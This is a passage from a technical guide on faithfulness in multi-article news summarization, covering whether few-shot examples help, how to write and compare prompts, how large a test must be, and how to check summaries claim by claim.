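The example articles had at most 150 tokens, while XSum articles average about 430 words and CNN/DailyMail articles about 770. A short article contains fewer facts, so its summary is more likely to include details the article doesn't support. The CNN/DailyMail examples were just as short and did no measurable harm, so short length alone doesn't explain the drop with XSum examples. It may still have made the XSum examples worse than usual, because removing the opening sentence takes away a larger share of a short article. Full-length XSum examples might have caused a smaller drop.

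Using the freelance summaries as examples would help distinguish between these explanations. If faithfulness stayed near 0.97, the faults in the original references would be the likely cause. If it still fell, rewording would be a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues released the summaries for other researchers but left the comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompts as an open question.

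### Later tests measured the wrong thing

Several later studies compared prompts with and without examples, but they scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Repeating the reference's unsupported details therefore also raises the score.

Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *SummIt*, tested ChatGPT on 1,000 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Adding examples raised its score for single-word overlap with the reference summaries from 39.4 to 40.0 on CNN/DailyMail and from 21.6 to 24.0 on XSum. The larger gain on XSum is consistent with ChatGPT imitating its examples, since XSum's references have a distinctive style. A judge model also rated the summaries about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale with examples, but it was rating general quality, not faithfulness specifically.

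Across the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, summaries that overlapped more with the XSum references tended to be slightly less faithful, with a rank correlation of −0.27. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation was positive, at 0.54. The XSum correlation became much more positive when the researchers used the freelance summaries as references instead. Higher overlap can therefore accompany either more or less faithful summaries, depending on who wrote the references.

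Tests on chat conversations have the same limitation. They used SAMSum, a collection of messenger-style conversations written and summarized by linguists. *Demonstration Notebook* (2024) reports overlap scores for Llama 3 8B of 32.8 with no examples, 33.4 with random ones and 35.8 with examples chosen by its own method. In *Don't Believe Everything You Read*, Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found that single-word overlap barely changed, from 0.39 with no example to 0.40 with one.

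Vakharia and colleagues also tried an example that pointed out a mistake. In the conversation, Amanda tells Hannah to text Larry, but the example summary said Amanda would text him. The prompt labelled the wrong name, and the model had to write a new summary and label its own errors in the same way. Overlap rose to 0.47. An example like this could plausibly make a model more careful about who did what, but we can't tell from the score whether it did, and the labelling instruction changed along with the example.

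### Human summaries of several articles

Someone writing a multi-article prompt might take examples from Multi-News, the largest news collection with several articles per summary. The human-written summaries in such a collection can be much less faithful to the articles than the model's own.

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, built 50 new source sets in the same way as Multi-News. They used recent stories that the models couldn't have seen in training. Annotators then marked every sentence with an unsupported detail in the human summaries and in zero-shot summaries by GPT-4:

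| Summaries of 50 source sets | Sentences with unsupported details | Share that were extrinsic (absent from the articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 62 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 40% |

The human summaries had about 45 sentences with details absent from the articles, while GPT-4's had 2. The human summaries also had more sentences that conflicted with the articles, roughly 17 compared with 3. The difference was much smaller for summaries of single news articles, where humans wrote 13 faulty sentences and GPT-4 wrote 8.

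The 62 sentences average 1.24 per human summary. If they were spread at random, about 29% of the summaries would have had none. That is close to the 37% of judgments of XSum's references that were favorable, so an example from a collection like Multi-News may be about as risky as one from XSum. The estimate is rough because the faulty sentences could have been concentrated in a few summaries, and the two studies used different annotators.

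Pu and colleagues gave GPT-4 no examples, so their results show how faulty the likely examples are, but not how much a model would copy from them.

#### How the missing facts get there

The editor may have had sources for many of these details when writing the summary. A dataset like Multi-News is built by following the links in published summaries and saving whatever text is there. If a link no longer leads to the article, the saved sources lack the evidence for facts the summary took from it.

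*Multi-News+* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human-written summary about a malaria vaccine, which describes a promising discovery in the blood of toddlers. Only one of its three source documents is about malaria. The other two are standard notices about how the Internet Archive, from which Multi-News collected its pages, gathers copies of websites. Other source sets contain system messages from Twitter or Dow Jones where an article should be.

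Editors also draw on what they already know, such as last week's coverage, a video they watched or a version of a story that the newspaper later changed. This is fine in a published news summary, but it is a fault when someone reuses the summary as an example of how to summarize the saved articles.

The 20% cost overrun in the Lomar summary could have arisen this way if an editor had linked to a ministry page with the first estimate of 3.33 million euros and the collector had saved only a "page not found" notice. The editor's sentence would be correct and sourced, but as an example it would show a model that a summary may compare a cost with an estimate that appears in none of the articles.

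#### Cleaning the collection

To find the useless documents, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each of the 56,216 human summaries together with its sources. The model generated five judgments, with reasons, on whether each source was relevant to the summary, and they took the majority vote. This cost about $550.

The model marked 27,052 of the 153,091 documents (about 18%) as irrelevant. In 379 sets, it found no relevant documents. People checked those sets and agreed with the model on 356 of them (94%), but this doesn't show how accurate the model was on the rest of the collection.

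A set with no relevant source makes a particularly bad example because its summary is a complete news story that the source articles don't support. Such sets are rare, and five examples picked at random would have about a 3% chance of including at least one.

The cleaned collection, Multi-News+, leaves out the irrelevant documents. Two older models matched the human summaries slightly better when trained on it than on the original version. For example, BART's single-word overlap rose from 48.6 to 49.2. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues, 2026) uses the collection to test how reliably models summarize several documents.

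The cleaning doesn't make the summaries safe to use as examples. Deleting the two archive notices from the malaria set removes text that could confuse a model, but it doesn't restore any articles they replaced. A set can also pass the check when its articles are relevant but support only half of the summary, because the model judged whether each document belonged with the summary and didn't have to check every sentence.

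### The case for human summaries

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, disputes the idea that models now summarize better than people. It compared human summaries with zero-shot summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The five datasets covered Chinese novels, science papers, recorded talks, European Union law and, in DiverseSumm, sets of ten news articles.

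Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. Across the datasets, they scored human summaries higher for faithfulness and amount of useful information. But they rated summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent, which again suggests that smooth prose doesn't reliably indicate whether the source articles support a summary.

The appendices report results for news separately. On a subset of 24 DiverseSumm source sets, the existing human summaries scored 0.32 points higher for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, than the average of the five models. The researchers then had people write new summaries of the same sets without AI tools, using the instructions the models had received. These summaries scored 0.38 points higher than the models.

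The newly written summaries are more useful evidence for someone choosing examples. The study doesn't identify who wrote the existing DiverseSumm summaries, and models may have seen them in training. The new ones avoid both problems, though 24 source sets is a small sample.

#### Checking against the articles or against the world

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also used four automatic checkers that split summaries into claims. In the main test, a claim passed if either the source documents or web pages supported it. A true detail could therefore pass even if no source document contained it.

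The 20% cost overrun in the Lomar summary could pass if the ministry's website confirmed it, but someone who promises readers a summary of the three articles needs a stricter check.

The researchers repeated the test with web access turned off. These are the average scores of the four checkers on news and on the science summaries in SciNews:

| Dataset | Human | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
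|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseSumm | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.737 |
| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.729 | 0.724 |

On SciNews, the human-written summaries ranked last because they included background from outside the paper, and their scores recovered when the checkers could use the web. SciNews was the only one of the five datasets where this happened. On DiverseSumm, the human-written summaries scored higher even when they were checked only against the articles.

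The differences between the scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. Taken literally, a score of 0.763 means that almost a quarter of the claims in GPT-5.4's news summaries had no support, although the prompt prohibited adding information. Some of those claims were probably supported by several articles together, and the checkers failed to make the connection. All four checkers also used GPT-5.4, so it graded its own summaries along with the others.

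#### Why the two studies disagree

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that earlier studies favored models because they counted every fact not in the source as an error, even if it was correct. That explains the SciNews result, but not why Pu and colleagues found so many more errors in human news summaries, since human summaries did better on DiverseSumm under the same strict rule.

A better explanation is that the two studies examined different kinds of human summary. The summaries in a collection like Multi-News come from editors who wrote for readers and could use anything they had read. The people who wrote new summaries for the 2026 study had the same articles and instructions as the models. The freelance writers in the 2023 test also worked from complete articles, and their summaries were far more faithful than the dataset references. The three results are consistent if faithfulness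 depends mainly on whether the writer worked from exactly the text that the checker later used.

No study has tested that explanation directly, and other differences may have contributed. Pu and colleagues counted faulty sentences, while the 2026 study used ratings and shares of claims. The studies also used different models, but that is unlikely to be the reason, because models from 2026 would have to be less faithful than GPT-4 was in 2023.

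### Details that leak from the examples

Details from the example articles in a few-shot prompt could end up in the new summary. Everything in the prompt affects the probability of each word, and the calculation has no built-in separation between the example articles and the ones to be summarized. The model has to infer which are which from the layout and the instruction. If an example covers a bridge collapse in another town, its death toll or its mayor could appear in the Lomar summary. Such a detail is unsupported even though it appears in the prompt, because the example articles aren't part of the source set.

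When each example includes several articles, the prompt contains much more text that could leak into the summary. If three average Multi-News examples preceded an average source set, more than three quarters of the news in the prompt would be about stories other than the one being summarized.

No published study seems to measure how often leakage happens in news summaries. The test by Zhang and colleagues gives indirect evidence, because raters would have marked a leaked name as unfaithful. On CNN/DailyMail, Instruct Davinci scored 0.98 with five examples, so leakage can't have been common there unless the raters missed it. Leakage may have contributed to the drop on XSum, since the ratings don't show whether the model copied an unsupported detail from an example or guessed it. But those examples were very short and came from unrelated stories, which probably kept the risk low.

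Details leaked from an example are easier to trace than most unsupported details. A program can list the names, numbers and quotes in the summary, remove those that occur in the source articles, and search the examples for the rest. A match doesn't prove that the detail came from the example, because a common name or a round number can appear in both by chance. Summarizing the same articles with different examples in the prompt helps to check this. If the detail repeatedly disappears when the example is replaced, it probably leaked from that example.

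### From one article to several

The evidence that examples in the prompt can reduce faithfulness comes from summaries of single articles. A study that used no examples found many unsupported details in reference summaries of several articles. Together, these findings suggest that using Multi-News summaries as examples would reduce faithfulness, but this is an inference.

*WebCiteS* (2024) has the closest design. It had models summarize several Chinese web pages in response to a search query and cite their sources. Its few-shot prompt included one complete example with a query, the source documents and a human-written summary. The researchers left out the example only for models they had trained on the task, so comparing the two setups would mix the effects of the example and the training.

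*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, the 2026 comparison on DiverseSumm, tried a one-sentence instruction, step-by-step reasoning, self-correction and different temperatures, but it didn't test prompts with example summaries.

The effect could be larger with several articles than in the 2023 test, because longer summaries leave more room for additions and a model that learns from an example to add background has more names and events to attach it to. It could also be smaller, because current models may follow an instruction such as "use only these articles" more closely than they imitate an example. We can't tell which of these matters more without a test.

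#### When examples may help

The closest recent case comes from medicine, where researchers used examples to address a problem with summarizing several sources. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, used GPT-4o to summarize a patient's history in one sentence, drawing on up to seven documents such as discharge summaries and scan reports. Without examples, the model often confused the timing of events and described something from an earlier hospital stay as part of the current visit.

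The researchers then added three examples to each prompt, all past cases with similar symptoms and records, each with a sentence written by a physician. In the final test of 99 emergency visits, physicians who didn't know the source of each summary rated the model's summaries 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the original physicians' summaries 3.40.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that examples can help with a specific fault. Golchini and colleagues didn't measure accuracy without examples, so the evidence for improvement over the zero-shot prompt is what they observed during development. The physicians' low score may also have the same cause as the missing facts in news collections. Reviewers checked every summary against the selected records, but the original physicians had met the patient and could include details missing from those records.

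A model makes the same kind of timing mistake in news when it dates Lomar's 2019 inspection to the week of the collapse. An example summary that keeps each event with its date might prevent this, and one that names the person behind every accusation might prevent lost attribution. Both ideas are reasonable, but no published results on news support them.

Examples written from the full set of source articles, with every claim checked against them, would at least remove the fault that best explains the drop on XSum. Details from the examples could still leak into the summary, and the examples could still encourage risky rewording. A recent model that already follows instructions well may gain as little from them as Instruct Davinci did on CNN/DailyMail.

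## Writing the prompt and testing it with and without examples

It is safest to start with a prompt that has clear instructions and no examples. Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that capable models could summarize faithfully from such prompts, and that some examples made their summaries worse. Anyone who wants to add examples can then test whether they help with the articles and model in use.

### A zero-shot prompt

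Yamaguchi and colleagues used a very short prompt for Multi-News+. It requests a factual summary of two to four sentences and adds: "Do not include information that is not supported by the source." That covers the main rule, but the model still has to guess what to do when articles disagree or lack an important fact. A fuller prompt for the Lomar articles could look like this:

```
Summarise the news articles below in 40 to 60 words.

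1. Use only what the articles state or clearly imply. Add no background.
2. Name the person or organisation behind every accusation, opinion,
   explanation and forecast.
3. Use quotation marks only for words that an article prints as a quote.
4. If a later article updates a figure, give the newer figure and its date.
   If articles disagree for any other reason, give both versions and
   say whose they are.
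5. End with a line that begins "Cause:". Give the cause and who stated it.
   If no article gives a cause, write "not stated".

[Article A | Lomar Courier | Monday 2 March 2026]
[text]
[Article B | Valley News | Tuesday 3 March 2026]
[text]
[Article C | National Post-Herald | Tuesday 3 March 2026]
[text]
```

A summary that follows these rules would be:

> A bridge in Lomar has collapsed, with 15 people hurt as of Tuesday. Mayor Ana Ruiz said, "We will find out why." An inspection found rust in 2019. An opposition councillor said budget cuts had delayed maintenance. The ministry estimates that repairs will cost 4 million euros.
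>
> Cause: not stated.

The last line matters because the articles mention rust and budget cuts, both tempting explanations for the collapse, but none gives either as the cause.

### How good the evidence for each instruction is

#### Using only the articles

The best evidence on this instruction comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for one claim, which fit what models learn in training in one version and conflicted with it in the other. A faithful summary reports the claim either way, but models often softened the conflicting claim, refused to summarize it, or reported its opposite.

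The researchers then told the models to report the document without adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". Across 15 models, the median gain in faithfulness was 8.8 percentage points, and GPT-4o gained 17.5. But five models got worse. Gemma 3 12B lost 6.6 points overall and 26.3 points on one group of sensitive social claims. Before the new instruction, it had often reported these claims accurately and added a separate disclaimer, which the study counts as faithful. The new instruction prohibited disclaimers. A newsroom that wants them can ask the model to put them on a separate line.

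The test used single, invented documents and covered changes to what a source says, not additions to it. The same problem could arise in news when an article quotes a politician's false claim about a vaccine. The evidence on additions is weaker and less encouraging, since a similar instruction barely helped in the GDELT Project's test with a 2023 model. The rule is still worth including in the prompt, but it can't replace checking the summary.

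Telling the model to reason step by step before it writes is riskier. With the conflicting documents, it reduced the share of faithful summaries from 69.6% to 54.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 66.7% to 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's summaries were often unfaithful because it treated the document as parody or a thought experiment. The harm is probably much smaller for ordinary news, which contains far fewer claims of this kind.

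#### Labels and dates

Outlet names let the model attribute a disputed figure, and dates let it tell an update from a contradiction. There is little direct evidence that these labels help. Alansari and Luqman cite a study in which tags embedded in the source text eliminated 98.88% of fabricated information, but they don't connect that figure to news summaries.

Lyu and colleagues also ran each article through HeidelTime, a program that finds expressions such as "yesterday" and converts them to calendar dates. Since this changes the text, an editor should keep the original for checking quotes.

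#### Conflicts

Models often miss a conflict between sources even when the prompt tells them to look for one. In *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave three models questions with five Wikipedia passages and one added passage that supported a different answer. The prompt told the models to reply "conflict" if the passages contradicted each other. On one of the two sets of questions, Llama 3 (70B) replied "conflict" in only 11% of cases, Qwen 1.5 (72B) in 9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 29%.

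The models are old, and summarizing is a different task from answering questions. A question needs one answer, while a summary can include both crowd estimates for a march without the model identifying the conflict. That is a reason to give the model a concrete action, as rule 4 does, instead of just telling it to watch for disagreements.

#### Missing facts

A prompt that asks for a particular kind of fact should also allow the model to answer that there is none. In *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*, GPT-3 answered four questions about a single article before summarizing it. One was "What are the important dates in this document?", which assumes the document has some. An article about a charity run in Bournemouth gave no calendar date for the race, but GPT-3 answered with May 2 and May 3, 2015.

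Only 46% of the dates GPT-3 listed for CNN/DailyMail articles, and 43% for XSum, matched dates that annotators considered important. For names, the figures were 77% and 71%. Real but unimportant dates also counted as mismatches, so not every mismatch was invented. The news experts who wrote summaries for the same study were told not to add dates that the article lacked, but GPT-3's prompt didn't include this instruction.

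The questions helped overall. On 50 articles from each dataset, annotators rated the resulting summaries slightly more faithful than ordinary ones, by 0.14 points for CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 for XSum on a scale from −3 to 3. So it makes sense to keep questions about important facts and add a "not stated" option, although the test by Belem and colleagues with subtopics the source texts didn't cover showed that models don't always use such an option.

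#### Attribution

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of telling a model to say who made each claim. Rule 2 includes this instruction because attribution is often lost and the loss is hard to detect afterwards. Attributing every statement could clutter a summary with phrases such as "police said" after an undisputed road closure, so the rule applies only to accusations, opinions, explanations and forecasts.

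#### Longer prompts are not always better

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) compared seven prompts in a pilot study with six models and eight abstracts of yeast research. The simplest prompt was the word "Summarise" followed by the abstract. Requesting "a concise abstract" made the summaries less similar in meaning to the source. Adding a request for five sections made no significant difference. Repeating one or two sentences from the abstract at the end of the prompt increased the summaries' word overlap with the abstract, and random sentences worked better than key ones.

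The pilot measured overlap with the source, which is a proxy for faithfulness, and no one checked the summaries for errors. A summary that copied most of the abstract but added one false number would score well, and a short, accurate paraphrase would score badly. Neither of the longer prompts told the model to avoid outside information, so the results provide little evidence about the rules in the Lomar prompt. When a summary covers several articles, copying sentences from them could also give one outlet's account too much weight.

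### When to add examples

Examples are most useful for a house style that is hard to describe and for models that follow instructions poorly. Plain GPT-3, for instance, could barely summarize CNN/DailyMail articles until it saw some. Examples can also teach a fixed format, but it is worth trying an empty template first:

```
What happened:
Numbers, with dates:
Who disputes what (or "not stated"):
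Cause (or "not stated"):
```

A template contains no facts from other stories, so there is nothing to leak into the new summary.

Even with weaker models, examples don't reliably help. Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz (2025), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks*, tested six older open models with zero, one, three, five and seven examples. These are their scores on CNN/DailyMail for single-word overlap with the reference summary:

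| Model | Best of five zero-shot prompts | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 38.2 | 38.3 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 41.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.2 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.4 | 32.5 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 27.6 | 28.4 |

Aly and colleagues conclude that examples improved performance in most cases, though the scores don't measure faithfulness. On this dataset, the gains over the best zero-shot prompt were small, and Mistral and Gemma scored lower with any number of examples. Llama 2's score fell by more than 8 points between one example and three, then rose by 11 with seven. Seven average CNN/DailyMail articles wouldn't fit within Llama 2's 4,000-token limit, so the example articles were probably short or cut off.

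### Choosing and checking the examples

The safest example summary is one written from exactly the articles that will appear with it in the prompt. Before using it, the prompt writer should split the summary into claims and mark the passage that supports each one. The writer should delete any claim without a supporting passage, even if it is true, and restore the attribution wherever the summary omits who made a claim. The writer should then check the quotes and numbers against the articles.

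Checking every claim is important because small error rates add up. Suppose three examples contain 24 claims in total and each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported. If the errors were independent, the prompt would have a 71% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

#### Conflicting and missing information

If all the examples are tidy, the model never sees what to do with an untidy story. At least one example should therefore include sources that disagree, and another should lack a fact that the format requests. These two are invented:

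```
[Article A | Port Gazette | Monday 4 May 2026]
Teachers marched through Velm on Sunday. Their union said 9,000 took part.
[Article B | Coast Daily | Monday 4 May 2026]
Police estimated Sunday's teachers' march in Velm at 4,000 people.
Summary: Teachers marched through Velm on Sunday 3 May. Their union said
9,000 took part, and police estimated 4,000.
Cause: not stated.
```

[Article A | Harbour News | Tuesday 9 June 2026]
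The ferry Alda stopped running on Monday.
[Article B | Coast Daily | Tuesday 9 June 2026]
The Alda's operator has cancelled all crossings until Friday.
Summary: The ferry Alda stopped running on Monday 8 June, and its operator
has cancelled all crossings until Friday.
Cause: not stated.
```

In practice at least one other example should have a stated cause, so that the model doesn't learn to write "not stated" every time.

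Park and colleagues provide some support for including conflicts. They compared five ordinary examples with a mix of three ordinary ones and two that contained contradictory passages. This is how often the models recognized a conflict on one of the two question sets:

| Model | No examples | Five ordinary examples | Three ordinary, two with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 24% | 35% |
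| Qwen 1.5 72B | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 24% | 32% |

The mix also did better on the other question set, though only by about 3 points for Qwen and GPT-3.5. It reduced accuracy on questions without a conflict by 0.4 to 1.8 points in the set shown here. Even in the best result, the model missed about two thirds of the conflicts.

The evidence for including an example with missing information is less direct. Park and colleagues used only ordinary questions with answers as examples, and even these raised GPT-3.5's recognition of unanswerable questions from 46% to 67%, though Llama 3 improved by only about 5 points. They didn't test examples with missing answers, but their results on conflicts suggest that showing the difficult case directly works better.

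#### Different topic, similar structure

A detail copied from an example into the summary is hardest to notice when the example covers a similar event, because the detail fits the story. By contrast, a ferry operator from an example would stand out immediately in the Lomar summary.

Some similarity may help, however. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 three examples similar to the question, it answered 48.8% of questions correctly, compared with 44.9% with three random examples. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 54.2% with random examples to 56.8% with similar ones. The researchers hid names before measuring similarity and excluded any example with the same answer as the question, which reduced the risk of an example leaking the answer.

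For news, this suggests choosing examples with a similar structure but different facts. A good match for Lomar would be a story in which a number changes between articles and someone makes an accusation, but with different names, places and figures from Lomar's.

#### The cost in length

*SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Multi-News source set and its summary average 2,626 tokens in total. Three examples of that length add 7,878 tokens to every prompt, or nearly 8 million tokens a day at 1,000 summaries a day.

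Current models can read prompts of this length, so the main drawbacks are higher cost, longer processing time and more text that could leak into the output. Shortening the example articles reduces all three. It does no harm as long as the example summary uses only what remains, so anyone who shortens an article has to check the summary again.

### Comparing the two prompts

Since results differ so much between models, a newsroom should run its own test:

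1. Collect source sets that resemble the real work, including some with conflicts. Use stories from after the model's training, and leave out any that helped in writing the prompt or the examples.
2. Write two prompts with identical instructions. Add examples to only one.
3. Run both prompts on every source set with the same model version and settings, and with the articles in the same order.
4. Request the same length in both prompts, and check that the summaries actually have similar lengths.
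5. Remove anything that identifies the prompt, mix the summaries, and give raters each summary with its source set but without the examples.
6. Record whether each summary has at least one unsupported detail. Record separately whether it omits the main news, because a model can avoid errors by writing almost nothing.

Longer summaries are more likely to contain an unsupported claim because they usually make more claims. If each claim had an independent 3% chance of being unsupported, 19% of summaries with 7 claims would have at least one unsupported claim, compared with 26% of summaries with 10. The extra text may also be less reliable, since Yang and colleagues found that faithfulness tends to fall toward the end of a summary.

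Length can influence overall ratings too. In *Multi²*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and a smaller version of it summarize each set of Multi-News articles with several prompts and merge the results. A judge model preferred the merged summaries to those from a single prompt. But the merged summaries were longer and contained more information, so the preference doesn't show that they had fewer errors.

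#### Judge models and the order of summaries

When a judge model compares two summaries side by side, it may favor one simply because of its position. Cao and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and calculated:

score = W × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (C − 0.5)))

W is the share of comparisons that a prompt's summaries won, using either the higher result of the two orders or their average. C is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the same summary in both orders. If a judge always chose the summary shown first, W would be 1 using the higher result, but C would be 0, and the score would be 0.007.

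Having the judge assess each summary separately is a simpler way to count unsupported details, and it avoids the problem of order. One line from Yamaguchi and colleagues' comparison prompt is useful either way, and for human raters too: "Use ONLY the Source Document to judge support."

#### Varying the examples

A test with one fixed group of examples may only show whether those examples were good or bad. SEAM, the benchmark by Lior and colleagues, addresses this by randomizing each run. It draws one of 20 wordings of the instruction, shuffles the documents, puts three examples from a pool of five in random order, and draws up to 100 new test cases. The researchers repeated this 10 times for each of seven open models.

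On Multi-News, the best model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 21.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7 across the 10 runs. Llama 3 70B scored 20.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and could easily have scored higher than Mixtral if each model had been run only once.

SEAM scored Multi-News by word overlap with the human summaries, which doesn't measure faithfulness. Every prompt had three examples, so the benchmark doesn't compare prompts with and without them. SEAM scored its set of business reviews on faithfulness and coverage combined, and the standard deviation of that score ranged from 1.3 to 5.5 points. The two scores use different scales, but this suggests that a stable overlap score doesn't guarantee stable faithfulness.

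The method works just as well with a better measure. To adapt it, the tester could write six examples: two with conflicting sources, two with missing information and two ordinary ones. Drawing one of each kind gives 8 possible groups, each with 6 possible orders. A random draw of three from a pool of five would often omit an important case. With 160 source sets, the tester could make 10 draws and use each for 16 sets, shuffling the articles each time but keeping their order the same for both prompts.

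### How many source sets the test needs

Suppose 20% of summaries have at least one unsupported detail when the prompt has no examples, and the aim is to detect a drop to 10%. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large. These give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formulas below.

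If each prompt gets its own source sets, the number needed per prompt is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.15:

n = [1.96 × √0.255 + 0.84 × √0.25]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 199

That makes 398 source sets in total. Smaller differences require many more. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 435 per prompt.

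#### Using the same source sets for both prompts

With a paired design, what matters is how many source sets change from one prompt to the other. Let i be the share that improve, meaning that the summary has an unsupported detail without examples but none with them, and let w be the share that get worse:

n = [1.96 × √(i + w) + 0.84 × √(i + w − (i − w)²)]² ÷ (i − w)²

If 15% improve and 5% get worse, the overall rate still falls by 10 points:

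n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.19]² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 155

The test then needs 155 source sets and 310 summaries. How much it saves depends on whether the same stories cause trouble under both prompts. In each row of this table, the rate falls from 20% to 10%:

| Sets that improve | Sets that get worse | Sets with errors under both prompts | Source sets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 8% | 108 |
| 15% | 5% | 5% | 155 |
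| 18% | 8% | 2% | 202 |

In the last row, errors under the two prompts are independent, so pairing no longer reduces the number of summaries needed, but it still halves the number of source sets to collect.

These calculations assume that raters find every error. If they missed 30% of the faulty summaries, rates of 20% and 10% would look like 14% and 7%, and the design with separate samples would need about 300 sets per prompt instead of 199. A small pilot to measure the raters' accuracy would therefore help in choosing the size of the full test.

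#### The McNemar test

Paired results call for McNemar's test, which ignores the source sets where both prompts had the same outcome. If b sets improved and c got worse:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Subtracting 1 makes the test more cautious with small counts. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the 155 source sets produced these results:

| | With examples: no unsupported detail | With examples: at least one |
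|---|---|---|
| **Without examples: no unsupported detail** | 116 | 8 |
| **Without examples: at least one** | 23 | 8 |

Then χ² = (|23 − 8| − 1)² ÷ 31 ≈ 6.3, and the p-value is about 0.012. The error rate fell by 9.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points. The examples probably helped, but the benefit could be quite small.

Zahraei and colleagues used the same test on their paired documents. In 70 pairs, one small model was faithful only to the claim that matched its training, and in 35 it was faithful only to the conflicting claim. That gives χ² ≈ 11.0 and a p-value of about 0.0009. The gap was less than 4 percentage points, but 940 pairs were enough to detect it.

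A small test can easily miss a useful improvement. With 40 source sets and the same proportions, the summaries would improve for 6 sets and get worse for 2, giving a p-value of 0.29. The tester should fix the number of sets in advance and not stop as soon as a result looks significant.

If the test doesn't clearly show which prompt is better, the one without examples is the better default because it costs less to run and can't introduce details from the example stories. The test should be repeated when the model changes, since even a simple instruction to stick to the source improved GPT-4o's results and worsened Gemma 3 12B's.

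## Checking a summary claim by claim

The test with 155 source sets produces 310 summaries, or 2,170 claims at seven per summary. Each claim must be compared with several articles, which is more work than most newsrooms can do by hand. A program can do a first check by splitting each summary into claims and searching every article for support. On the main benchmark for such programs, four systems with published error rates miss between a fifth and a third of the unsupported claims and also reject many supported ones. Their results are therefore most useful for choosing what a person should check.

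### The procedure

```
split the summary into claims
rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone

for each claim:
    for each article:
        find the passages most relevant to the claim
        support  = highest support score among them
        conflict = highest contradiction score among them
    if no article's support reaches the threshold:
        join the best passages of every two articles and score again
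    support and conflict both reach the threshold -> disputed
    only support reaches it                       -> supported
    only conflict reaches it                      -> contradicted
    neither reaches it                            -> absent
    save the verdict, the articles and the passages
```

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the usual threshold is 0.5. "Disputed" means that one article supports the claim and another contradicts it. The saved passages matter as much as the verdict, because they let an editor check a claim in seconds without searching every article again.

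### Splitting the summary into claims

A sentence can be mostly right and still contain an unsupported claim. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a summary of an interview about flight delays. According to one sentence in the summary, airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, and experts disagree. That sentence contains four claims: the airlines' view on weather, their view on labor, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the interview, the expert accepted the excuse about weather and rejected only the one about labor, so only the claim that experts disagree about weather is unsupported.

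Splitting sentences into separate claims helps an editor find the faulty part, but it doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. Tang and colleagues broke sentences into two to four facts each and accepted a sentence only if every fact passed. GPT-4's average score rose from 75.3 to 75.6, while their own best checker's fell from 74.7 to 73.3. Checking each fact separately also cost two to four times as much.

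Moving from checking whole summaries to checking single sentences seems to help more. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that combines the answers of several models. On summaries of full-length news articles, it was right in 15 cases where one of those models, judging the summary as a whole, was wrong. Eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. The count is only a rough guide, because Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, and AI agents did this error analysis without a human check.

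#### Making each claim readable alone

Claim 7 in the Lomar summary reads "That is 20% over the first estimate", and nobody can check it without knowing what "that" refers to. The rewritten version is "The 4 million euro cost of repairing the Lomar bridge is 20% over the first estimate."

Many claims in benchmarks are ambiguous or impossible to verify. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected claims from 14 sets of test data and had a language model read each one without its source. They discarded about 42% for one of these reasons, including "This is not considered overpopulation." The true share may be lower, since a model made the decision.

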